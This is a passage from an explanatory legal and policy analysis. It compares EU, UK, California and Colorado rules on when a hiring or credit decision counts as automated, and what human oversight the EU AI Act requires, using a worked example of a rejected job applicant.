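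Huq could fairly say that a proper audit would have found the flaw at once, since the software only did simple arithmetic based on a false assumption. But officials had a legal warning before the scheme began, so they would have learned little from an audit that they could not already have known, and somebody would still have had to act on its findings.

### Someone to answer, and the moral crumple zone

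The accountability argument is that when a decision wrongs someone, somebody must be able to explain it, put it right and bear the consequences. Software has no money to pay compensation and no job to lose, so on this argument a person must make the decision.

Someone can answer for a decision without a person having made it. A carmaker answers for faulty brakes even though no employee approves each press of the pedal, and an employer could likewise answer for its software. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the public service's code of conduct over Robodebt. They had to answer for how they ran the scheme, even though they had not decided each debt.

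Defenders can reply that this came years too late. If nobody in particular decides, the vendor can blame the employer's settings and the employer can blame the vendor's model, whereas a named person has to decide before the refusal goes out. The point about timing is fair, but it holds only if she has some control over the outcome.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, examines how people are blamed for the failures of systems they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice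 flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Elish argued that public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how automation had left them unprepared.

The aftermath was similar when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but in such cases the nearest person has usually made some mistake that others can point to.

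A legal duty to involve a human can create a "crumple zone", meaning a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Suppose a recruiter has twenty seconds for each application and no way to find out how the screening tool scored it, and she signs 950 refusals. If the tool turns out to discriminate, her employer can claim that a trained professional made every decision.

The accountability argument therefore holds only if the person who answers for the result had real power over it. On that condition, whoever bought the tool, set the cut-off and decided how long the recruiter could spend on each file should answer for the result, rather than the recruiter.

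### How Colorado divides fault

Colorado's new act deals with part of this problem. In lawsuits for unlawful discrimination arising from a decision in which software played a material part, it requires courts to divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. For example, a vendor that sells software for scheduling shifts is not liable if an employer decides on its own to use it for hiring. Neither company can defend itself by saying that the software made the decision.

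If an applicant wins $50,000 and the court finds the vendor 70 per cent at fault, for example because it trained the tool on biased records, the vendor owes her $35,000 and the employer $15,000. The act does not create joint and several liability, which would let her collect the whole sum from either company, but it doesn't change existing law on this either. If the vendor is insolvent, she may lose most of the award unless existing law lets her collect the vendor's share from the employer.

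Companies often use contracts to undo such a division. A vendor with a strong market position might require every customer to indemnify it, or cover whatever it has to pay. The act voids such a clause to the extent that it covers a company's own acts or omissions that breach Colorado's discrimination law. An exception applies to a vendor whose customer used the tool in an unintended way, if the vendor had supplied the documentation the act requires. Insurance remains lawful, so a careless vendor may pay only a higher premium.

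Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, note that the 2024 law had no framework like these rules, and they advise companies to review their vendor contracts immediately. They also report that the legislature removed the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, compulsory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. Colorado now relies less on requiring companies to prevent harm and more on the threat that they will have to pay for it afterwards.

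The act keeps the two companies from passing the cost to each other by contract, but it does little to protect the recruiter. It assigns fault to developers and deployers, and she is neither, yet nothing in it stops her employer from dismissing her over the tool's results. A court might also treat her failure to notice the bias as her employer's fault, which would reduce the vendor's share.

For applicants, the main limit is that the liability rules apply only to discrimination and the act gives them no new right to sue. If the score of 41 came from a misread diploma date and had nothing to do with a characteristic such as race, sex or age, the applicant has no claim against either company under these rules. The act does give her a chance to correct the date and ask for a human review.

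## When a decision counts as automated

A Colorado applicant can correct a misread diploma date and ask for a human review only if the act covers the decision to refuse her. Every law of this kind has such a threshold, and its effect depends heavily on how it treats human involvement. If a law exempts any decision that involves a human, an organisation can avoid it by having someone approve the system's decisions without reviewing them. At five seconds each, a recruiter could approve 950 refusals in about 79 minutes.

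In the EU, the UK and California, whether a decision counts as automated depends on what the person involved did. If they did too little, it still counts as automated. In Colorado, it depends mainly on how much the software's output affected the decision, so the state's act can apply even when a person made the decision.

### The EU: decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting without any human intervention. A company may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, legislation authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. It must then provide safeguards, which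 generally include human intervention on request. If a decision is not solely automated, Article 22 does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR does.

The EU's data protection authorities have rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a company escape Article 22 by having anyone approve the result. Under their guidelines, revised in February 2018, Article 22 still covers a decision when an employee routinely applies the software's output without any actual influence on the result. To take a decision outside the article, human involvement must be more than "a token gesture" and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but judges have reasoned similarly.

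In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and shut out of its app. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that specialist staff then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before it dismissed a driver. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021, but the Court of Appeal found the human involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The number of people involved is evidently a poor guide to whether a decision counts as automated, since Uber said two employees had to agree but could not substantiate its description of their work.

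The same court also ordered Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, to explain its automated scoring of drivers, which included an estimate of how likely a driver was to commit fraud. Such scores are often only one input to a later decision, which raises the question of whether the score can itself be the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on when a decision counts as automated, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit reference agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said its business customers made the actual decisions.

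The Court held that calculating the score was itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. It was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty under the rules on automated decisions to tell her.

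This makes it much harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. If a bank clerk signs every refusal but nearly always follows the score, the score itself already counts as the decision. The Court did not say how strongly a company must rely on a score, so it is unclear whether following it less often than in "almost all cases" would be enough. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to hiring. SCHUFA calculates scores for its own business and sells them to many lenders, whereas a recruitment vendor often processes applications only on the employer's instructions. The employer would then probably be responsible for both the score and the refusal.

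In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. The current article states a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The new version would list the situations in which a company may make them. It would also specify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would help an employer or lender that wants to automate openly. The threshold for counting a decision as solely automated would change little, because the word "solely" would stay and the case law on it presumably would too. The proposal is separate from the amendments that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, and it can change the GDPR only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, both approve it.

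### The UK: "no meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version in February 2026 and put the idea behind the EU guidelines into legislation. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates a person's characteristics or behaviour. Scoring each job applicant from 0 to 100 is almost certainly profiling, so if a refusal follows the score closely, the recruiter will need to do more for her involvement to be meaningful. Ministers can also make regulations that declare whether human involvement in particular kinds of case counts as meaningful. These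 regulations could make the law more certain, but they could also let a government accept a weak form of review that a court would have rejected.

The UK has changed the rules for automated decisions more than the test for what counts as one. In the EU, a company needs one of the exceptions before it may make a significant decision by software alone. In the UK, it generally may do so if it tells people, lets them put their case and contest the decision, and offers human intervention. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. A British employer therefore has less to gain from pretending that a recruiter made the decision, because it can often admit that software did and offer the safeguards. Pretending could still save it the cost of providing those safeguards to 950 people.

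### California: replacing human decision-making

California's threshold is the "substantially replace" test in its definition of ADMT. Software meets that test when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan sets out, human involvement has three requirements:

- The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output.
- The reviewer must review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
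- The reviewer must have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A person who fails any of these requirements does not count as human involvement. For example, a recruiter might read every application closely and be free to invite anyone, but believe that a score of 41 means the applicant is better than 41 per cent of the others. The score is actually the software's estimate of how long the applicant would stay in the job. Because the recruiter does not know how to interpret the output, the business has made the decision without human involvement under California's definition.

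The test is more concrete than "meaningful", and an employer can design a process around it, but it does not specify how long the analysis must take or how often a reviewer should disagree with the software. Suppose a recruiter understands the score, spends forty seconds on each application, and may overrule the software but never does. Her employer would say that she meets all three requirements. A regulator might reply that spending forty seconds looking for confirmation of the score is not analysis, but would have to establish what she did in that time.

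The California Privacy Protection Agency originally proposed a wider definition. According to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, several commenters feared that it would apply to nearly all common business software, including spreadsheets, calculators and tools that only assist a human decision. An earlier draft gave the example of a spreadsheet analysis used to decide whom to promote. The agency left the example out of the final text, but the National Law Review points out that a spreadsheet can still be ADMT if it replaces human decision-making. The final definition therefore depends less on how sophisticated the software is than on whether a person considers the result.

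If the recruiter's involvement is sufficient, the software is not ADMT for that decision, and California's ADMT rules give the applicant no right to notice, an opt-out or an explanation. The result can differ between applicants in the same hiring round. A recruiter who carefully considers the fifty best-scoring applications and refuses the other 950 by score alone has presumably provided human involvement only for the fifty.

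### Colorado: software that "materially influences" a decision

Colorado's act covers software that decides alone and software that helps a person decide, as long as the output "materially influences" the decision. According to the statute, as quoted in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a negligible one, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The definition does not mention how careful the human was. The industry group CCIA (2026), whose members include large technology companies, complained that this threshold was significantly lower than California's and asked the department to tighten it.

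The legislature left it to the department to clarify the threshold, and in August 2026 the department asked for comments on two possible standards. Under the broader standard, a factor is negligible only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental, and it does not become negligible merely because other factors mattered more. Under the narrower standard, a factor is negligible if it is not a substantial factor, and it may be negligible if independent information played a significantly larger role.

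Suppose an employer gives 80 per cent of the weight to a recruiter's mark and 20 per cent to a software score, and interviews everyone whose total reaches 65. The recruiter gives an applicant 60 and the software gives her 41, so her total is 56.2 (48 plus 8.2) and the employer refuses her. A software score of 85 would have brought her to 65. Under the broader standard, the score is more than trifling, because a better one would have got her an interview. Under the narrower standard, the employer can argue that the recruiter's assessment counted for four times as much and pointed towards refusal anyway. In the view of Byte Back (2026), a blog by the law firm Husch Blackwell, companies would therefore find it easier to stay outside the act under the narrower standard.

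Under both proposals, the department would presume material influence if the output was about the person concerned, the outcome was consistent with it, and either the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision or the company used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. The company could rebut the presumption with evidence.

By October the department had chosen the narrower standard. Crenshaw (2026) supported that choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. But he objected to the presumption, which he thought confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who agrees with an accurate tool for her own reasons will still trigger the presumption, because her outcome is consistent with the tool's output. This will happen more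 often as the tool and the reviewer become more accurate. Crenshaw argued that this removed much of the incentive to carry out a human review. He wanted the department to apply the test of a significantly larger role directly, without presuming anything from agreement, and to exclude tools that only apply cut-offs set by people.

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), writing from twenty years in recruitment, reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that under Rule 6.2 the state presumes a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The August drafts referred to review by the decision-maker. Since the deployer is the whole company, an employer may find it harder to avoid the presumption by arguing that only a colleague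 of the decision-maker saw the score.

To rebut the presumption, an employer can offer evidence about the person who decided:

- She independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output.
- She had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- She had the authority to conduct her own review.
- She had the subject-matter expertise for it.

The employer can also show that its decision was inconsistent with the output. That would help if it had rejected someone who scored 90, but not with the applicant who scored 41, because rejecting that applicant was consistent with the score.

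The first, third and fourth items closely resemble California's three requirements, but in Colorado they serve as a defence. A California business whose reviewer meets the test is outside the rules from the start, whereas a Colorado employer whose recruiter saw the score is presumed to be covered by the act until it produces evidence. Colorado also explicitly lists time, and a recruiter with twenty seconds per application will not have had enough.

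In a hiring example from the adopted rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. Colorado still presumes material influence because the manager saw the score during the decision, but the employer can probably rebut the presumption if it has evidence of the manager's review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has nothing to rebut the presumption with.

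Crenshaw's criticism applies to this example, since even a manager who interviews everyone starts out under the presumption. He is right that agreement with a score does not prove that the score caused the decision. But the presumption settles only who has to produce the evidence, and the employer has the calendar, the interview notes and access to the manager. An applicant could hardly prove from outside that a recruiter relied on a number. The claim about incentives is weaker, because an employer that carries out a real review and keeps a note of it gains a defence it would not have if it skipped the review. The burden will be heaviest on small employers that review applications conscientiously but write nothing down.

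Employers could also have the recruiter record "invite" or "refuse" for each application before seeing its score. The broader August standard listed this kind of record as evidence, and it would be good evidence of independent judgement under almost any version of the test. Assessing the applications this way would take her the 83 hours that the employer bought the software to save, but it would limit the risk that she defers to the score without noticing, and it might improve decisions.

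Privacy and consumer groups pressed for stronger rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified at the hearing on 26 October. The narrower standard is a worry for consumers because it may let a company avoid the act by documenting that other factors outweighed the score. In the example with the 80 and 20 per cent weights, a better software score would have changed the result, yet the employer could reasonably argue that the act does not apply.

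However, even a wrong presumption only makes the act's duties apply to the decision. It does not establish that anyone discriminated.

The rules may not matter in practice for some time. Staney notes that they were adopted but not yet final in early December, that only the attorney general can enforce the act, and that companies have sixty days to correct a violation. A court order has also paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. SIFMA (2026), which represents the US securities industry, had asked for enforcement not to start until January 2028. The rules directly affect its members and other lenders. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), they expressly include decisions about existing loans and debts.

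### The hiring case under the four thresholds

In this example, the recruiter understands what the score measures, has authority to invite anyone and has enough time. Each law is assumed to otherwise apply to the employer. She sorts the list by score and refuses the applicant who scored 41. In one version she never opens the application, and in the other she reads it properly and forms her own view.

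| Law | Threshold | She sees only the score | She also reads the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Decision based solely on automated processing | Covered | Probably not covered, unless she still draws strongly on the score |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | No meaningful human involvement | Covered | Probably not covered |
| California's regulations | Software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Covered | Not covered |
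| Colorado's act and adopted rules | Output materially influences the decision | Covered | Presumed covered; the employer can rebut this with evidence of her review |

In the first column of answers, all four laws treat the refusal as automated even though a person sent it. She had authority and time but used neither, and under the EU guidelines and California's test, unused authority is not enough to make the decision hers.

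In the EU, the UK and California, the decision no longer counts as automated if the recruiter reads the application. The applicant then loses the protections for automated decisions, which seems right if the recruiter really considered her. In Colorado, reading the application only gives the employer a defence. The Colorado act would cease to apply, with no need for evidence, only if neither the recruiter nor anyone else at the company used the score.

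The table assumes that the recruiter reads the application properly. If she opens it after seeing the score of 41 and only skims it for reasons to agree, her review may not meet California's second requirement or count as "meaningful" involvement in the UK. In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling gives the applicant an additional argument, especially if the employer's records show that nearly everyone below some score is refused. If the employer has set a cut-off of 60 that the recruiter cannot change, the decision will be covered under all four laws even if she reads every word, because she has no authority to act on what she reads.

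Not every cut-off has this effect in Colorado. The broader August standard gave the example of a minimum grade average that a company documents and applies consistently, and Crenshaw reports that the October draft also accepted consistently applied hard cut-offs as grounds for rebuttal. If a hospital refuses everyone without a nursing licence, an unlicensed applicant would be rejected whatever the software's output. A minimum score is different when the software produces the score, because the cut-off then makes the outcome depend on the software's output.

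The applicant sees the same refusal letter in either version and does not know whether anyone read her application. The employer makes the first judgement about whether the law applies, and Colorado's presumption helps only if somebody tests that judgement. An employer confident of its evidence may decide that the act does not cover its tool and send no disclosure, so she may never learn that there was a score. If the employer accepts that the act applies, she should learn a good deal. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* includes an example letter telling an unsuccessful candidate that the employer gave an automated score the same weight as her interviewers' scores.

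## Human oversight of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. A recruiter who reads an application properly and forms her own view will probably take a refusal outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, but the AI Act still covers the scoring tool she uses. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a law firm's blog post, reports that under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a tool counts as high-risk whether or not a person takes part in the decision.

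The Act exempts listed systems that do only minor jobs, such as a narrow procedural task. But as Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) points out, any system that profiles people remains high-risk, including software that scores applicants from 0 to 100.

The Act regulates how people must be able to oversee a high-risk system, but leaves open who makes the decision. In the Commission's online edition of the amended text, Article 14 covers the system's design, Article 13 its instructions, Article 26 the deployer's duties, and Article 86 explanations for the people affected.

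### What Article 14 requires of the system

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A vendor breaks this rule if it gives an employer no way to monitor or correct a hiring tool after the sale, even if it tested the tool thoroughly beforehand.

The second paragraph sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight matters especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and record-keeping. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly warns against treating oversight as a catch-all. A vendor cannot train its tool on biased hiring records and rely on the recruiter to correct the bias. The aim also covers risks from "reasonably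 foreseeable misuse". If the vendor describes the score as advice but can foresee that busy recruiters will treat it as final, it has to design for that use.

Under Article 14(3), oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a vendor of hiring software could make the software hold every rejection until a person releases it, or could instead instruct employers to check a sample of rejections before sending the rest.

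The fourth paragraph lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each depends on both companies. The Act does not specify the means, so the second and third columns below are only examples for the hiring case.

| The overseer must be able to | The vendor could supply | The employer could arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A list of known weak spots, and a view of all 1,000 scores by group | Training on the weak spots, and someone who looks at the totals |
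| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | A screen that hides the score until the recruiter has noted her own view | A regular check of how often recruiters depart from the score |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 41 measures | Recruiters who have read and understood it |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that moves an applicant out of the reject pile | Authority and time to use the button |
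| Intervene in the system or stop it | A control that halts scoring and holds unsent refusals | A named person who may use it, and another way to continue hiring |

The second of these is unusual because it concerns the overseer's awareness of her own habits. A vendor could perhaps satisfy it with an on-screen warning, even if the warning didn't reduce recruiters' reliance on the score. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it does.

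### The two-person check for biometric identification

The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which mostly means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover passport gates that only confirm that travellers are who they claim to be.

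Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will accept only one false match in a hundred. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and follows it, the rate stays at one in ten. Even two people who work separately will tend to make the same mistake when the photograph is blurred, so the benefit is probably in between. Under the Act's preamble, the person operating the system may be one of the two, and automatically logging both verifications could be sufficient. Such a log would show that two people had clicked, but not that they had judged the match independently.

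The check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of this technology, and a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the check where people most need it. Defenders of the exception can answer that an officer looking for an armed suspect in a live crowd may have no time to find a second checker.

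For searches of recorded footage, Article 26 still generally requires the police to obtain authorisation from a judicial or similar authority within 48 hours. It also bars them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the software's output, although one person's confirmation might satisfy this second requirement.

### What the vendor hands over and what the employer arranges

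Hiring has no comparable check, and oversight depends on what the vendor tells the employer and how the employer uses it. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to cover the tool's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the oversight measures. When appropriate, they must also give the tool's performance for particular groups. Good instructions for the hiring tool might explain that the score estimates how long an applicant would stay in the job, give its error rate, and warn that it underrates people with gaps in their employment history. A recruiter who knew this would have reason to doubt a score of 41 for an applicant with such a gap.

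Article 26 requires the employer to take measures to ensure that it uses the tool according to the instructions. The employer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Unlike Colorado's rules, Article 26 does not mention time. "Support" could reasonably include it, since a recruiter with twenty seconds per application can make little use of her training, but an employer could dispute that interpretation.

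The employer must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. For example, a monthly check might show that the tool marks down everyone with an employment gap. If this gives the employer reason to think that using the tool as instructed puts fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the vendor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay and stop using the tool. This duty could help applicants who never complained, because it does not depend on anyone disputing a refusal.

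An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at the workplace. A separate paragraph covers job applicants, who are not yet workers, by requiring deployers of listed systems to inform the people about whom the system makes or helps make decisions. The applicant with a score of 41 should therefore learn that the employer used AI, even if a recruiter read her application carefully. Under California's rules on automated decisions, she would have no right to notice if the recruiter had done so.

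An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to sift CVs may take on a provider's duties as well as its own. Data Protection Report lists building an agent for such a purpose as one way an organisation becomes a provider, and Article 14 then applies to the agent's design. The chatbot's original provider must normally help, for example by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

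Developers have good reason to specify whether a general-purpose system is intended for high-risk uses. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines assume that it is unless the provider consistently excludes those uses. An employer that ignored the exclusion could become responsible for overseeing a system without having any right to learn about its weaknesses.

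### What the rejected applicant can ask for

Article 14 gives the applicant no right to a human decision. It requires that overseers can override the tool, but it does not require anyone to open her application, before or after the refusal. An employer might well comply with Article 14 even if the software sent all 950 refusals while one trained person watched the results and could stop it. To get a person to look at her case, she would have to rely on the GDPR's safeguards for solely automated decisions.

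Under Article 86 of the AI Act, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a listed high-risk system, with an exception for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on her, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It would hardly be enough for the employer to tell her that AI formed part of a thorough process. A useful answer would be that she scored 41, that the cut-off was 60, and that an eighteen-month gap in her employment lowered her score.

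*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC (2026), argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15*, describes the explanation as a foundation for exercising other rights. It adds that anyone with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. In a hiring case, the authority can investigate the tool and the employer, but the Act gives it no power to reconsider the job application.

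Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc, this is likely to limit the article's practical effect, because the GDPR contains an equivalent right. But the GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions. Article 86 requires only that the employer based its decision on the tool's output, so it should be most useful when a recruiter took a real part in the decision and the GDPR right does not apply.

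Applicants may not yet be able to use Article 86. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. An employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027. It could also cite the exemption for tools already on the market, which include every hiring tool in use today. The employer probably has the better argument for now.

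### Fines

Under Article 99, a provider that breaks its high-risk duties, or a deployer that breaks Article 26, can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

The 2026 amendments extended this lower maximum to "small mid-cap" companies. Orrick defines these as companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. For a company with 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million, the amendments cut the maximum fine from €15 million to €3 million.

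Article 99 does not list a breach of Article 86 among those that carry these fines. Member states must set their own penalties for an employer that refuses to explain a decision, so the consequences may vary widely between countries.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties (to December 2027 for hiring tools) and made several other changes that affect oversight. It did not amend Articles 13, 14, 26 or 86.

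The amendments rewrote the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which has applied to providers and deployers of all AI systems since February 2025. The original text required them to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes it as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That somewhat overstates the difference, because the original duty already required only best efforts.

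The new wording of Article 4 should matter little for overseers of high-risk systems once Article 26 applies, because Article 26 still requires competence and training. Until December 2027, however, the weakened Article 4 is the only training duty in the Act that covers a recruiter who uses a scoring tool.

Some products may also no longer have to meet Article 14 in full. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product-safety law protects people at least as well as the Act does, and it can limit the Act's duties there, including those in Article 14. The amendments have also moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028. Neither change affects hiring tools.

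If a company builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office now supervises that company, while a national authority supervises the employer using the tool. When oversight fails because the screen is confusing and the recruiter is untrained, each authority may be responsible for only half of the case.

### The state of the standards and guidelines

The legislators left much of the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard arrived in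 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management.

The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, lists 7 August 2026 as the draft's publication date and 7 October as the deadline for public comments. According to DIN, the draft covers terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector, and is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It may therefore be of little help to an employer deciding how many minutes a recruiter needs for oversight.

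DIN charges at least €105.20 for a copy of the draft, a small sum for a software company but one that may deter a jobseeker who wants to comment. Outsiders' access to the process has become a concern. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports a request that the Commission make the standards bodies' work more transparent.

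The European Commission's guidance is also incomplete. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are a draft for comment, and the consultation closed on 23 June. Lewis Silkin notes that the guidelines are not binding. They appeared more than three months late and cover only classification; guidance on the obligations will follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The 2026 amendments require that later guidance to cover Article 26 as well as Article 14, so employers should eventually get official advice on staffing.

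### Whether "proportionate" oversight means anything definite

Until then, providers and deployers must work out for themselves how much oversight is proportionate. A vendor could argue that a hiring tool needs only an on-screen warning, while a trade union could argue that a person must read every low-scoring application. Article 14 does not clearly rule out either view.

Defenders of the wording can reply that a precise rule would be wrong for most uses. Requiring five minutes of human attention per case might suit job applications but would be useless for an automatic braking system. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a law for all sectors has to be open to interpretation. But it objects that people trust accurate systems more and therefore catch fewer of their failures, so better systems are harder to supervise.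 The post's claim that Article 14 does not acknowledge such problems is unfair, since the article names automation bias. However, the article does little about it beyond requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of it.

The vagueness makes it hard for an authority to decide whether a company complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. With a checklist, an inspector would confirm that the recruiter has had training and has an override button. In an experiment, the inspector might plant 20 clearly wrong scores among the 1,000 and count how many she corrects. If she corrected only four, the employer would still pass the checklist, even though she missed 80 per cent of the errors.

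An authority needs some idea of what effective oversight is to choose between such tests. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw on law, psychology, philosophy and computer science to define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, people must monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. They assess the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

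Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this:

- **Handover:** a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, for example when the software cannot read a scanned diploma.
- **Error detection:** a person recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it, for example when the recruiter notices that the score of 41 depends on a wrong date.
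- **Synergy:** a person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, up to the point where human and machine together do better than either would alone.

Synergy is harder because overrides can also be mistakes. A recruiter who corrected four wrong scores but introduced errors into ten accurate ones would have detected some errors and still left the applicants worse off overall.

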